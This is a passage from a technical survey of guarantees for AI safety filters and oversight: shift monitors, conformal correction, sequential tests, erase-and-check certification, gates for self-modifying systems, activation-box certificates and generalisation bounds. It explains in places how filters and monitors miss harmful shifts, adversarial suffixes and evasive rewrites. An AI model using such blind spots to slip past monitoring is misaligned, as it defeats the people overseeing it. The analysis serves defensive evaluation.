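Leong cautions that the experiment tests whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. Because the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, a filter that correctly gave every new prompt a high score would have caused an alarm. If a filter gave new harmful prompts the same scores as harmless ones, the score distribution would stay the same and the monitor would raise no alarm, even though the filter missed every harmful prompt. The long-document tests also show that an alarm need not involve harm. The software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, so in 200 of the 300 examples the classifier received only harmless text.

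The shifts were also far larger than most operators should expect. A change in 1% of traffic moves the true gap by at most 0.01, but two samples of 100 continuous scores from the same source differ by about 0.12 on average. The monitor is therefore unlikely to detect a new attack that makes up 0.1% of traffic.

False alarm rates on the streams without a shift ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. These streams shared prompts with the ones used to set the alarm level, so the rates aren't an independent check. If the same rates held for every block of 500 live requests, a service with a million requests a day would have 40 to 190 false alarms daily.

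The problem was worse with mixed traffic. When Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative sample reduced it to 2.6%. Leong ran this test only on DeBERTa.

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) turns Langford's held-out calculation into a monitor by replacing the error count with the number of inputs on which a classifier's confidence passes a threshold. The calculation gives a lower limit on the share of traffic that passes, and too many violations in a window suggest a shift. The method needs no labels and did well on image classifiers, but it also cannot detect confident mistakes. Monitoring the filter's internal vectors instead would catch some changes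 that don't affect the scores. In a smaller test, a monitor of this kind built by Leong detected all 120 shifted streams in the first full window, though it too responds to harmless changes.

### When the correction fails silently

After an alarm, Leong's system applied weighted conformal prediction, which was meant to repair the filter's prediction sets. A prediction set lists the labels that the system can't rule out, and its coverage is the share of inputs whose true label is in the set. Leong estimated the weights with a logistic regression on the filter's internal vectors and kept them between 0.1 and 10.

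For Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Text-Moderation, the regression separated calibration prompts from live ones perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of coming from live traffic, so every weight fell to 0.1. Equal weights leave the calibration set unchanged, so the correction did almost nothing. The software gave no error, and the usual formula for the effective number of examples returned 300 out of 300, which looks like a perfect result.

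Reducing the vectors to 32 dimensions prevented the perfect separation for the two large filters. On public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both filters' weights collapsed at 128.

These gains are weaker evidence than they look. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the live ones harmful, so the test changed the labels as well as the inputs. Leong didn't measure the size of the prediction sets. A set that contains both labels always includes the correct one, but someone else then has to decide whether the prompt is harmful. Leong also measured the gain for only two filters and one kind of shift.

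### Why inputs cannot reveal a change in labels

The problem in the earlier example of two hospitals with identical requests but different rules can also arise when one operator changes its rules. Suppose an operator starts forbidding medical advice on Monday, and users keep sending the same requests. A monitor that uses only inputs, scores or internal vectors and has a 5% false alarm rate will detect the change 5% of the time, however much traffic it examines. The λ in the soundness condition accounts for this case.

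*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two monitors in parallel, one that uses only inputs and one that also uses correct labels. The paper reports two separate tests on medical spending data, the first changing the mix of people and the second changing the relationship between people's characteristics and the outcome. In the second test, the monitor with labels raised an alarm and the input-only monitor stayed low. An operator can use both monitors to diagnose a shift, since alarms from both suggest that the inputs have moved too far for the system to adapt, while an alarm from only the monitor with labels suggests that the correct answers have changed.

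### Tests that can run indefinitely

An ordinary test limits the false alarm rate for one look at the data. If we run an independent test at the 5% level every day, the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 days is 64%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a test whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

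The test first computes an upper bound on the filter's error on P from held-out examples. As labelled live examples arrive, it updates a lower bound on the live error, and this bound holds at all times simultaneously. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. It assumes nothing about the form of the shift, and one version allows the live distribution to keep drifting.

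Such limits often come from a betting argument. Suppose the acceptable miss rate is 5%, and a monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money. For every labelled harmful request, it multiplies the money by 2.9 if the filter missed the request and by 0.9 if the filter caught it. At a true miss rate of 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1/20, so an alarm set at 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely.

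If the miss rate has risen to 20%, the money grows by about 14% per harmful request in the long run and reaches 20 units after roughly 25 harmful requests. If the miss rate has risen only to 10%, the same bet takes about 260 harmful requests to reach 20 units. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected detection delay depends inversely on how much the shift raises the loss. When one live request in 1,000 is harmful, finding 25 harmful requests by random sampling requires labelling about 25,000 requests.

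A test of the error rate is not set off by harmless changes, a property Podkopaev and Ramdas consider essential. They trained a classifier on clean handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. Only moving the digits sideways, which people would hardly notice, consistently caused an alarm.

The WATCH monitor instead ranks how badly the model fits each new labelled example against earlier examples, and tests whether these ranks are spread evenly. It also reweights the earlier examples by estimated density ratios, so a mild change in inputs needn't cause an alarm. In the medical data, it detected a harmful change in labels after about 116 examples, compared with 537 for the Podkopaev and Ramdas test, with the false alarm probability set at 1% for both. Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH with small networks on tables and images, not with safety filters. The reweighting also depends on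 density ratios, which Leong found hard to estimate from the internal vectors of safety filters.

### Adapting with a few labels

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that gets no feedback on its own verdicts. For each request, the system either outputs a prediction set or sends the request to a reviewer, who returns the correct label. The method therefore works without feedback only on the requests it handles itself, and it still needs labels for about 5% of requests.

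The system keeps a list of K candidate thresholds, which determine how many labels go into a set. It chooses requests for review at random. Each reviewed request shows how every threshold would have done, and dividing the result by the review rate makes it an unbiased estimate for the whole stream. The system then chooses thresholds with good estimates more often. Over N requests, with a review rate of N^(−1/3), the expected coverage is at least

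β − (2√(ln K) + 1)/N^(1/3),

where the operator sets β, and each request sent to review counts as a failure.

Skalse and colleagues tested this on a filter with 14 labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. They trained it only on plainly worded prompts. Its accuracy was 78.5% on new prompts of that type and 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade detection. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the sets included the right label for 72.1% of the 6,404 rewritten prompts and contained three labels on average. The formula guarantees only 48% in this case. Over a million requests, it would guarantee about 70% and require 10,000 reviews.

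Like overall error, coverage over all requests is a poor measure of the miss rate when harm is rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the 10,000 reviews would include only about ten harmful requests. The guarantee also assumes that the stream is fixed in advance. It covers an attacker who knows the filter and the algorithm, but not one who changes the next request after seeing how the system answered the last.

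## The case for verification in place of statistical guarantees

A filter with a certified miss rate of 1% can still fail every time on one particular prompt, because that rate is an average over a distribution. An attacker who finds the prompt can send it again or share it. Norm bounds and held-out certificates both have this weakness. Advocates of verification therefore want proofs that cover every case in a specified set.

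One such proof covers attackers who append a string of tokens to a harmful prompt to get it past the filter. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, an OECD catalogue entry, describes the defence, called erase-and-check. It removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs the filter on each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the added string is no longer than the number of tokens removed, one of these versions is the original harmful prompt. The defence therefore catches every such attack on any prompt that the filter would have caught without the string. The share of harmful prompts that the filter catches without an added string must still be estimated statistically.

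### A gate for systems that change themselves

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that classifiers cannot safely control a system that keeps modifying itself. At each step, the system proposes one change to its parameters, and a gate accepts or rejects it. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability qₙ (its miss rate) and a safe one with probability sₙ. Scrivens requires the sum of the qₙ to be finite, which leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. The sum of the sₙ must be infinite, because otherwise improvement eventually stops.

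A classifier gate reduces the changed parameters to a vector of features x and accepts the change if x lies in some region A. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, in the sense that any region with probability zero for unsafe changes also has probability zero for safe ones. The theorem then states that

sₙ ≤ C · qₙ^β,

where C and β are constants and β is between 0 and 1. If qₙ is at most c/n^p for some p > 1, the sum of the sₙ is finite.

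To prove the inequality, let r(x) be how many times likelier x is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. The probability s of accepting a safe change is the average, over unsafe changes, of r(x) times an indicator that equals 1 inside A and 0 elsewhere. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of such a product. For any α > 1,

s ≤ (average of r(x)^α)^(1/α) · q^((α−1)/α).

The first factor does not depend on the gate, so it serves as C, and β is (α−1)/α. For α = 2 this is the earlier chi-squared bound, s ≤ √((1 + χ²)·q), with unsafe changes replacing training inputs and safe changes replacing live inputs. The earlier bound helped the developer by limiting errors on live traffic, whereas this one limits correct decisions.

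If qₙ = c/n^p, then sₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^(pβ), and these terms have a finite sum if pβ > 1. The proof therefore requires the average of r(x)^α to be finite for some α above p/(p−1). Suppose qₙ = 1/n² and the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. With α = 3, C is about 2.7 and sₙ is at most 2.7/n^(4/3). Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten proposals on average, however long the system ran.

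The result depends on the schedule. With qₙ proportional to 1/(n ln²n), the total risk is still finite, but the best classifier for these bell curves accepts an unlimited number of safe changes. Scrivens acknowledges this exception and adds a limit for a finite number of steps. If the total risk over N steps is at most B, the best policy is to spread it evenly, and the sum of the sₙ is at most

N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

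where Δ is the distance between the bell curves in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a million steps with B = 1 and Δ = 1, this is 87. A gate that took no risk and accepted half of all safe changes would reach 500,000.

### The ball of parameters

Scrivens proposes a gate meant to do this. It starts from parameters that have passed a full safety check with some margin. For a robot controller, the margin is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle on a fixed list of test journeys. If K is a Lipschitz constant for the robot's path as a function of the parameters, no change shorter than the margin divided by K can cause a collision on those journeys, so the gate accepts every change inside a ball of that radius. When the parameters get close to the edge of the ball, another full check can start a new one.

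The ball is also a rule that accepts some changes and rejects others, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses the resulting parameters, while the theorem's classifiers use only features. Whether a change is safe depends only on the resulting parameters, so safe and unsafe changes never coincide in parameter space. They overlap only if the features leave out whatever distinguishes them. Under the overlap assumption, the ball could keep its zero risk only by accepting nothing. A classifier that used the distance from the starting parameters as a feature could copy the ball exactly. The theorem therefore separates gates with less information from gates with more, which is a weaker conclusion than Scrivens's recommendation to build safety gates on verification instead of classification.

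### The companion experiments

Scrivens tested both kinds of gate in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). The main system was a neural controller with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot past three obstacles. Random changes to the parameters left it safe about 19% of the time. All 18 classifier configurations failed the two requirements, including a deep network with 100% training accuracy. One small network, trained only once, accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another, retrained as data accumulated, rejected every change after step 42.

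These failures are weak evidence for the theorem. Most of the classifiers kept a fixed threshold, so their miss rates were roughly constant, and any constant miss rate above zero adds up to infinite risk. Every imperfect classifier would fail this test, whether or not the theorem were true. In a synthetic test with well-separated data, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and failed for the same reason.

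The ball accepted all 500 changes, and all of them were safe. However, the changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had to judge, and a gate that accepted everything would have had the same record. For changes of the larger size, Scrivens puts the ball's acceptance rate at less than one in a million.

Scrivens has provable Lipschitz constants for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but other experiments used estimated constants. In one of these, where a simulated arm had to avoid obstacles, one run out of five accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks, whereas valid constants and margins would have allowed none.

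At the scale of language models, the constants are only estimates. For GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, Scrivens fine-tuned 147,456 added parameters, measured how fast the model's performance changed in 100 random directions, and included a safety factor of 5. That factor is probably far too small. If the function is close to linear near the starting point, its steepest slope is about √147,456 = 384 times its typical slope in a random direction, and would usually be about 140 times the largest of 100 random slopes. Fine-tuning follows gradients, so it is more likely than random noise to move in a steep direction.

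Scrivens also derives a formula for the constant in a transformer. The derivation multiplies each layer's constant by how much all later layers can stretch its output, as in the spectral bounds, but the final check omits these stretch factors. If each of 11 later layers could double a change, the omitted factor for the first layer would be 2,048.

The largest test was a fine-tuning run of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters. The ball accepted 158 of 200 steps, and the model passed all 42 full safety checks, each consisting of ten adversarial prompts. But a ball can preserve only the properties that its safety check measures. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks, and the final model was unsafe by that standard.

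### A filter with a fixed error budget

A safety filter judges requests, and its operator usually tolerates a constant miss rate, q. The theorem's inequality still holds for such a filter, with s as the share of harmless requests it passes, but has no damaging consequence. If traffic is steady and q stays at 1%, s stays constant too, and the filter is as useful after a billion requests as at the start. The collapse in the theorem comes from requiring q to shrink towards zero.

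The version for a finite number of steps is more relevant, because an operator might limit the total number of misses. Suppose harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves far enough apart for a filter to miss 1% of harmful requests while passing 99% of harmless ones. If the operator allows only one expected miss in a million harmful requests, the same filter must flag 54% of harmless requests. This may be a good reason not to rely on a filter alone against catastrophic misuse. The ball is no substitute, though, because it certifies small changes to a model's parameters and implies nothing about new prompts.

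Both of Scrivens's papers are preprints, and as of October 2026 neither appears to have been peer reviewed or to have received a published reply. Review would probably have caught some mistakes, such as one in the extension to distributions that change over time, where the condition pβ > 1 becomes p > α instead of p > α/(α−1). The basic inequality is standard and doesn't depend on this step.

### Boxes of harmful activations

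Verifying a filter on every harmful prompt would require a formal description of harm. Young argues from information theory in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of such an ambiguous concept must be incomplete. A critic commenting on *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers verification suited to well-understood closed domains, which exclude natural language. Dickson argues more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no engineered system deployed in the physical world has guarantees as strong as some advocates propose.

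Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, use examples in place of a definition. They run known harmful prompts through a fine-tuned classifier, collect the vectors that reach its last layer, and draw a box around them. They check whether the classifier flags every vector in the box, including vectors that no known prompt produces.

This is easy to answer because the last layer computes σ(w·x + b), where w and b are learned weights and σ is the sigmoid, an increasing function. The lowest output in the box therefore occurs where w·x is lowest. The box limits each coordinate separately, so each term wᵢxᵢ can be minimised on its own, by setting xᵢ to its lower limit if wᵢ is positive and to its upper limit if wᵢ is negative. These choices give one corner of the box, and if the classifier flags that corner, it flags every point in the box.

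For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and let the first coordinate lie between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. The worst corner is (1, 1), where w·x = 1 and the output is 0.73. The box passes with a threshold of 0.5 and fails with one of 0.8. Kezins and colleagues first rotate the box so that it fits the data more tightly. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the check remains exact.

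They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes from 10,000 toxic prompts in ToxiGen, a public dataset. Every configuration failed, whether they used one box or a separate box for each cluster of prompts. The single boxes were bound to fail because each classifier had already scored some of the 10,000 prompts far below its threshold (as low as 0.003 for Llama, with a threshold of 0.80), and a box around all the prompts has to include those. Counting each classifier's mistakes on the same 10,000 prompts would have revealed the problem.

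A box can also fail when the classifier makes no mistakes on real prompts. Suppose 4,096 independent coordinates are each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, with weights of 1/64 or −1/64. At the box's worst corner, w·x = −64, which is more than 100 standard deviations from the mean. Kezins and colleagues can't convert a failing point back into text, so they can't tell whether any prompt maps to it.

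Their second method fits a mixture of bell curves to the harmful vectors. Since w·x + b also follows a bell curve within each component, the share of the mixture above the threshold has an exact formula. The table compares this share with the classifiers' results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts. The lower threshold is the highest one that catches all 100 harmful test prompts.

| Classifier | Mixture flagged, balanced threshold | Harmful test prompts flagged, balanced threshold | Mixture flagged, lower threshold | Harmless test prompts flagged, lower threshold |
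|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% | 80% | 3% |

Kezins and colleagues call the mixture figures probabilistic certificates, but they are exact only for the fitted mixture. For BERT and Llama, they differ from the measured rates by 31 and 20 points, which is too much to be explained by chance in a sample of 100. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same test prompts, which inflates the measured rates, but probably not by that much. At the threshold that gives BERT its 100%, it also flags more than half of harmless prompts. This paper too is a preprint, apparently without peer review or a published reply.

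### Whether live requests fall inside the region

If a box did pass, the live miss rate would be at most the share of live harmful requests whose vectors fall outside it. That share can be large even without a shift. When Kezins and colleagues built a box for Llama from 9,900 harmful prompts, it contained only 23 of 100 other harmful prompts from the same dataset. A certificate for that box would have guaranteed only that the miss rate on such prompts was at most about 77%, although the classifier caught all 100 of its harmful test prompts.

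To estimate the share of live harmful requests that falls outside the box, the developer needs a labelled sample of those requests. The developer can use the same sample to count the filter's misses directly. Those misses can never outnumber the sampled requests outside a certified box, so the box cannot improve on the held-out bound for that sample.

A certificate would still offer some protection against an attacker, because no request inside the certified box would pass, but the attacker could search outside the box. Kezins and colleagues note that a kind of harm missing from the prompts used to construct the box gets no certificate. Their certificate also covers only the last layer, so it does not limit where the rest of the network maps a new prompt.

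## Whether weight-norm bounds give useful numbers for real filters

A norm bound is useful to an operator only if it is well below 1 when the developer computes it from a real filter's weights. A rough check for a fine-tuned filter needs only the dimensions of the weight matrices and the magnitudes of their entries.

### A 12-layer encoder

An encoder is a transformer that turns a whole prompt into vectors, which a final layer can score. One with 12 layers of width 768 is about the size of the 86-million-parameter filters that Leong monitored. Suppose each layer is a single 768 by 768 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, a common starting value for such models. The 589,824 squared entries of each matrix add up to about 236, so its Frobenius norm is about 15, and the product of the twelve norms is about 1.7×10^14. With 100,000 examples and B = γ = 1, the √d bound of Golowich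 and colleagues then has a complexity term of about 5.5×10^12. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 3×10^32 labelled prompts.

These figures are only an illustration, because a real transformer's attention, normalisation layers and residual connections violate the theorem's conditions. A real layer also has about six large matrices instead of one.

The Frobenius product again far overstates how much the network can stretch an input. A random matrix with these entries has a spectral norm of about 1.1, and the product of twelve such norms is about 3.5. For the same network, the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues is about 170 before constants and logarithms, which is ten orders of magnitude smaller than the Frobenius-based bound but still vacuous.

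Even γ = 1 is a generous assumption here. A matrix of this kind shortens a typical vector to 55% of its length, and the ReLU then removes about half of the remaining squared length. After 12 layers, a typical input would shrink to about a hundred-thousandth of its original length, so hardly any example could reach a margin of 1. Trained matrices are not random, and normalisation layers prevent this shrinkage in practice, but the bound does not account for either fact.

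Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, proved a bound that uses the Frobenius norm of only the first layer and the spectral norms of the others, and doesn't otherwise depend on depth or width. For the encoder, the product of these norms is about 48 instead of 10^14. But the number of examples the bound requires is exponential in the square of the ratio of this product to the permitted error. For an error of 0.1, that square is about 230,000.

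### A linear probe on frozen activations

A frozen encoder is a fixed way of turning prompts into vectors, provided that the labelled prompts were not used to train it. Training a probe on those vectors adjusts only the probe's weights, so the bound needs to cover only those weights. This is why the linear probe in the running example, with a weight vector of norm at most 10, has a complexity term of only 6.3 points.

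Sahoo and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments is a more realistic case. Before training, they rescaled each of the 896 coordinates to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the 7,000 training comments. The rescaled vectors therefore have an average squared length of 896, and the square root of that, about 30, can take the place of B. Strictly, the rescaling should be computed from other data, because the theorem treats the inputs as given.

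The paper assumes a weight length of about 30 instead of reporting a measured one, but its training objective implies a much lower limit. The objective is the average loss plus λ times the squared length of the weights, with λ = 1. Weights of zero give an average loss of ln 2, so the squared length of the trained weights is at most (ln 2)/λ, which limits the length to 0.83. This limit follows from the objective alone, so the developer can calculate it before seeing any data.

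The paper describes λ = 1 as the default of the software library scikit-learn. That default adds half the squared length to the *sum* of the losses, which is a far weaker penalty and allows a length of up to 98 with 7,000 examples. The table gives the complexity term for each reading at γ = 1.

| Source of the weight length | Length | Term with 7,000 examples | Examples needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
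| Penalty as the paper writes it | at most 0.83 | 0.60 | 250,000 |
| Length the paper assumes | 30 | 21 | 320 million |
| Library's default penalty | at most 98 | 70 | no number is enough |

More data doesn't help in the last row because the limit on the weights grows as √m, which cancels the 1/√m in the bound. Counting parameters would give √(896/7,000), or 0.36 before constants, which is better than any of the three. A larger margin could help in the second and third rows, but typical scores in the paper are about 1, so few examples would reach that margin.

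A weight-norm bound can therefore be useful for a linear probe, but only with a strong penalty on the probe's weights and far more than 7,000 examples. Testing on the 2,000 comments that Sahoo and colleagues held out gives an upper bound on same-distribution error of 2.7 percentage points above the measured rate, whatever the weights.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

Norm bounds that are too large might still change in the right way, for instance by shrinking as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether they do on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on training sets of different sizes. They updated the weights after each example and stopped when the network classified 99% of its training data with a margin of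 at least 10.

The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4. As a result, the spectral bound and the PAC-Bayes bound both grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the error to about 37% of its former value and make the bounds almost five times as large. The bounds still grew with larger values of γ. Nagarajan and Kolter did not plot the bound of Golowich and colleagues, but expected it to behave similarly because it contains nearly identical norms.

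The theorems' 1/√m rate holds when the limits on the norms stay fixed, but the networks in the experiment needed larger weights to fit more examples. The finding also depends on how the networks were trained. The bounds behaved better when each update used more examples, and Nagarajan and Kolter state that their results don't rule out success with an explicit penalty on the weights.

### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

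Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a case in which no refinement of the norms could help. Each input has a small informative part, 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The rest of the input is noise, a random vector with a squared length of about 32 and N coordinates, where N is much larger than m.

Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds y times the input to the weights for every training example. The weights on the informative part become 2mu, which contributes 4 to the margin of any input. The weights on the noisy part are the sum of the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its y. The noise in a new input is nearly orthogonal to this sum, so the margin is about 4 and the classifier is almost always right. A training example's own noise is part of the sum, which adds 32 and brings its margin to about 36.

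Reversing the sign of the noisy part of every training example, without changing the labels, makes the noise subtract 32 from each margin. The margins fall to about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. But the reversed noise is as likely as the original, so the altered set is as likely a training set as the real one.

Uniform convergence requires measured error and true error to be close for every classifier that training might produce, on every training set outside a single excluded group of probability δ. Here the classifier's true error is near 0, but its error on the altered set is 100%. The altered sets can't all be excluded, because each training set is the altered version of another, and excluding one from every pair would remove half of the probability. The uniform bound is therefore close to 1 even when the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all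 with low test error. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds fail here too. A held-out test would work, because fresh examples are independent of the training noise.

This construction needs more noisy coordinates than training examples, and most probes have fewer. The probe in the toxicity experiment had 896 coordinates and 7,000 examples. A second construction shows that wide networks can fail even with fewer coordinates than examples. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They used about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, and the test error fell steadily as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. The learned boundary was accurate almost everywhere but wrong close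 to the training points.

Some problems are learnable without uniform convergence. Magen and Shamir give an example with linear predictors, in which stochastic gradient descent provably succeeds.

### Which measures track generalisation

A measure that ranked filters correctly would help a developer choose between designs, even if its absolute value were uninformative. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 measures ranked image classifiers. They varied seven training choices, including depth, width, batch size and weight decay, with three options for each, which gave 2,187 classifiers, all trained to about the same training loss. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000.

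For each measure they calculated Kendall's τ, which compares the networks' ranking by the measure with their ranking by the actual generalisation gap. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if the measure's ranking is random. The third column converts τ into the share of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties.

| Measure | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
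|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | 23% |
| Frobenius distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | 37% |
| Frobenius norm of all the weights | 0.073 | 54% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 74% |
| The true gap with a little noise added | 0.714 | 86% |

The path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. Sharpness depends on how much the weights can change before the network's training error passes 10%. The last row shows roughly how well an excellent measure could do.

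The spectral bound was worse than guessing at ranking networks by their generalisation gap. It did worst when only depth changed (τ = −0.908), as deeper networks had larger bounds but smaller gaps. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also reduced the gap while increasing the norms. A developer who chose the network with the smaller spectral bound would usually have chosen the one with the larger gap.

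Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that an average can hide failures. They compared pairs of settings that differed in only one choice, trained ten networks at each setting, and counted how often each measure correctly predicted which setting had the smaller generalisation gap. Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures had at least one pair of settings for which its prediction was wrong every time.

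This standard is strict, since one bad pair out of many is enough to fail it. The results for each type of change are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some Frobenius-norm bounds grew with the data in small, shallow networks. Norm-based measures did better than the rest when only the learning rate changed. No measure was reliable for depth or width. The evidence on width is limited, though, because only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings differed by more than noise when width changed.

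Both studies tested image classifiers on data from the same source as the training set, so they do not show which measures predict errors on live traffic. A measure that failed in these studies might still rank safety probes correctly, since a probe has no depth to vary.

### Why no formula is tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that we should expect such failures when the VC dimension of the class of classifiers is at least twice the number of training examples. Their theorem covers any formula that estimates the true error from the training set, the trained classifier and that class.

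Suppose there are 200,000 possible prompts, a filter class that can label them in every way, and a developer with labels for 100,000 of them. One training procedure ignores the data and always produces the same filter, which happens to label every prompt correctly, so its error is 0. Another fits the 100,000 labels and labels the rest effectively at random, so its error is about 25%. The two procedures can produce the same filter from the same training set. A formula that estimates error from only the filter and the training set must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 12.5 points in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that errors of this size affect roughly half of the combinations of procedure and labelling that they consider.

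A formula that also depended on the training procedure could give different values for these two cases. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a procedure learns certain sets of rules well, no such formula can estimate its error accurately for every distribution. One example is parity rules, which depend on whether an even or odd number of chosen bits are 1. For a natural family of procedures that learn some of these rules, no such formula can reliably estimate the error to within 25 points.

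The first theorem does not cover a linear probe with 5,377 weights and 100,000 examples, because the probe's VC dimension is far below 200,000. A fine-tuned encoder with 86 million weights probably falls within it. But the theorem allows any relation between prompts and labels, and real judgements of harm are not random. It still means that no formula can be tight for large filters in general without an assumption about the data or the training procedure. Gastpar and colleagues want anyone who proposes a bound to state that assumption. They also acknowledge the opposing view that a bound need not be tight in every case, because anyone can check whether it is tight for a particular trained model.

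### What the defenders can claim

The standard reply, as Dziugaite and colleagues record, is that the constants are loose and that bounds are meant to identify qualitative patterns or suggest better algorithms. The experiments weaken the claim about qualitative patterns, because the bounds gave the wrong pattern for depth in one large study and for training set size in another.

Regularisation is the stronger argument. Jiang and colleagues note that penalising some norms directly can improve generalisation. A penalty can also repair a bound, as in the toxicity probe. If λ multiplies the squared length of the weights and the rest of the objective is the *average* loss, the limit on the weights does not depend on the sample size m, and the complexity term falls as 1/√m. The growth that Nagarajan and Kolter observed then cannot occur in a linear probe. However, the penalty makes the scores smaller,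 which may leave many examples short of the margin.

Norm bounds can also give reasonable numbers for small networks built to keep their norms small. Suppose a two-layer probe has each layer held to a Frobenius norm of 2 and takes activations of norm at most 1. With 100,000 examples and γ = 1, the √d bound has a complexity term of 6.7 points, about the same as for a linear probe with a weight norm of 10. The activations determine whether the two-layer probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts by a margin of 1, and the developer would see the answer in the measured part of the bound.

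### Compression and random weights

Two other kinds of bound have produced numbers below 1 for networks with many more weights than training examples. The first kind uses PAC-Bayes theory. Jiang and colleagues credit Dziugaite and Roy (2017) with obtaining such bounds by searching many distributions of weights for the one with the best guarantee. Nagarajan and Kolter object that results of this kind apply only to a modified network, such as one with random weights, and are difficult to extend to the original. This matters to a scientist who wants to explain the original network, but an operator could deploy the modified one instead.

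Compression bounds measure the length of a filter's description. Suppose the developer can write down the trained filter in K bits, using a code and a value of K fixed before seeing the data. At most 2^K filters have such descriptions, so the earlier formula for a finite list applies, and with probability at least 1−δ the generalisation gap is at most

√((K·ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2m)).

With 100,000 examples, K must be at most about 2,880 bits, or 360 bytes, to keep this below 10 points. The original language model doesn't count towards K if it was fixed beforehand, so K only has to cover the changes made using the labelled prompts.

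| What the labelled prompts determined | Bits | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A 50-token instruction, from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens | 848 | 0.054 |
| Changes to an encoder along 300 directions fixed in advance, 8 bits each | 2,400 | 0.091 |
| A probe with 5,377 weights, 8 bits each | 43,016 | 0.39 |
| All 86 million weights of an encoder, 8 bits each | 688 million | 49 |

The prompted filter has the best guarantee, even though the model behind it may be by far the largest. The bound holds even if the developer tried every possible 50-token instruction and chose the one that did best on the training prompts. But the bound limits only the gap between measured and true error, and a prompted filter may have a high measured error.

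Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) restricted training to a small set of directions so that the model would compress well. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studied how such bounds change as models and their training data grow together. Both papers bound next-token loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next.

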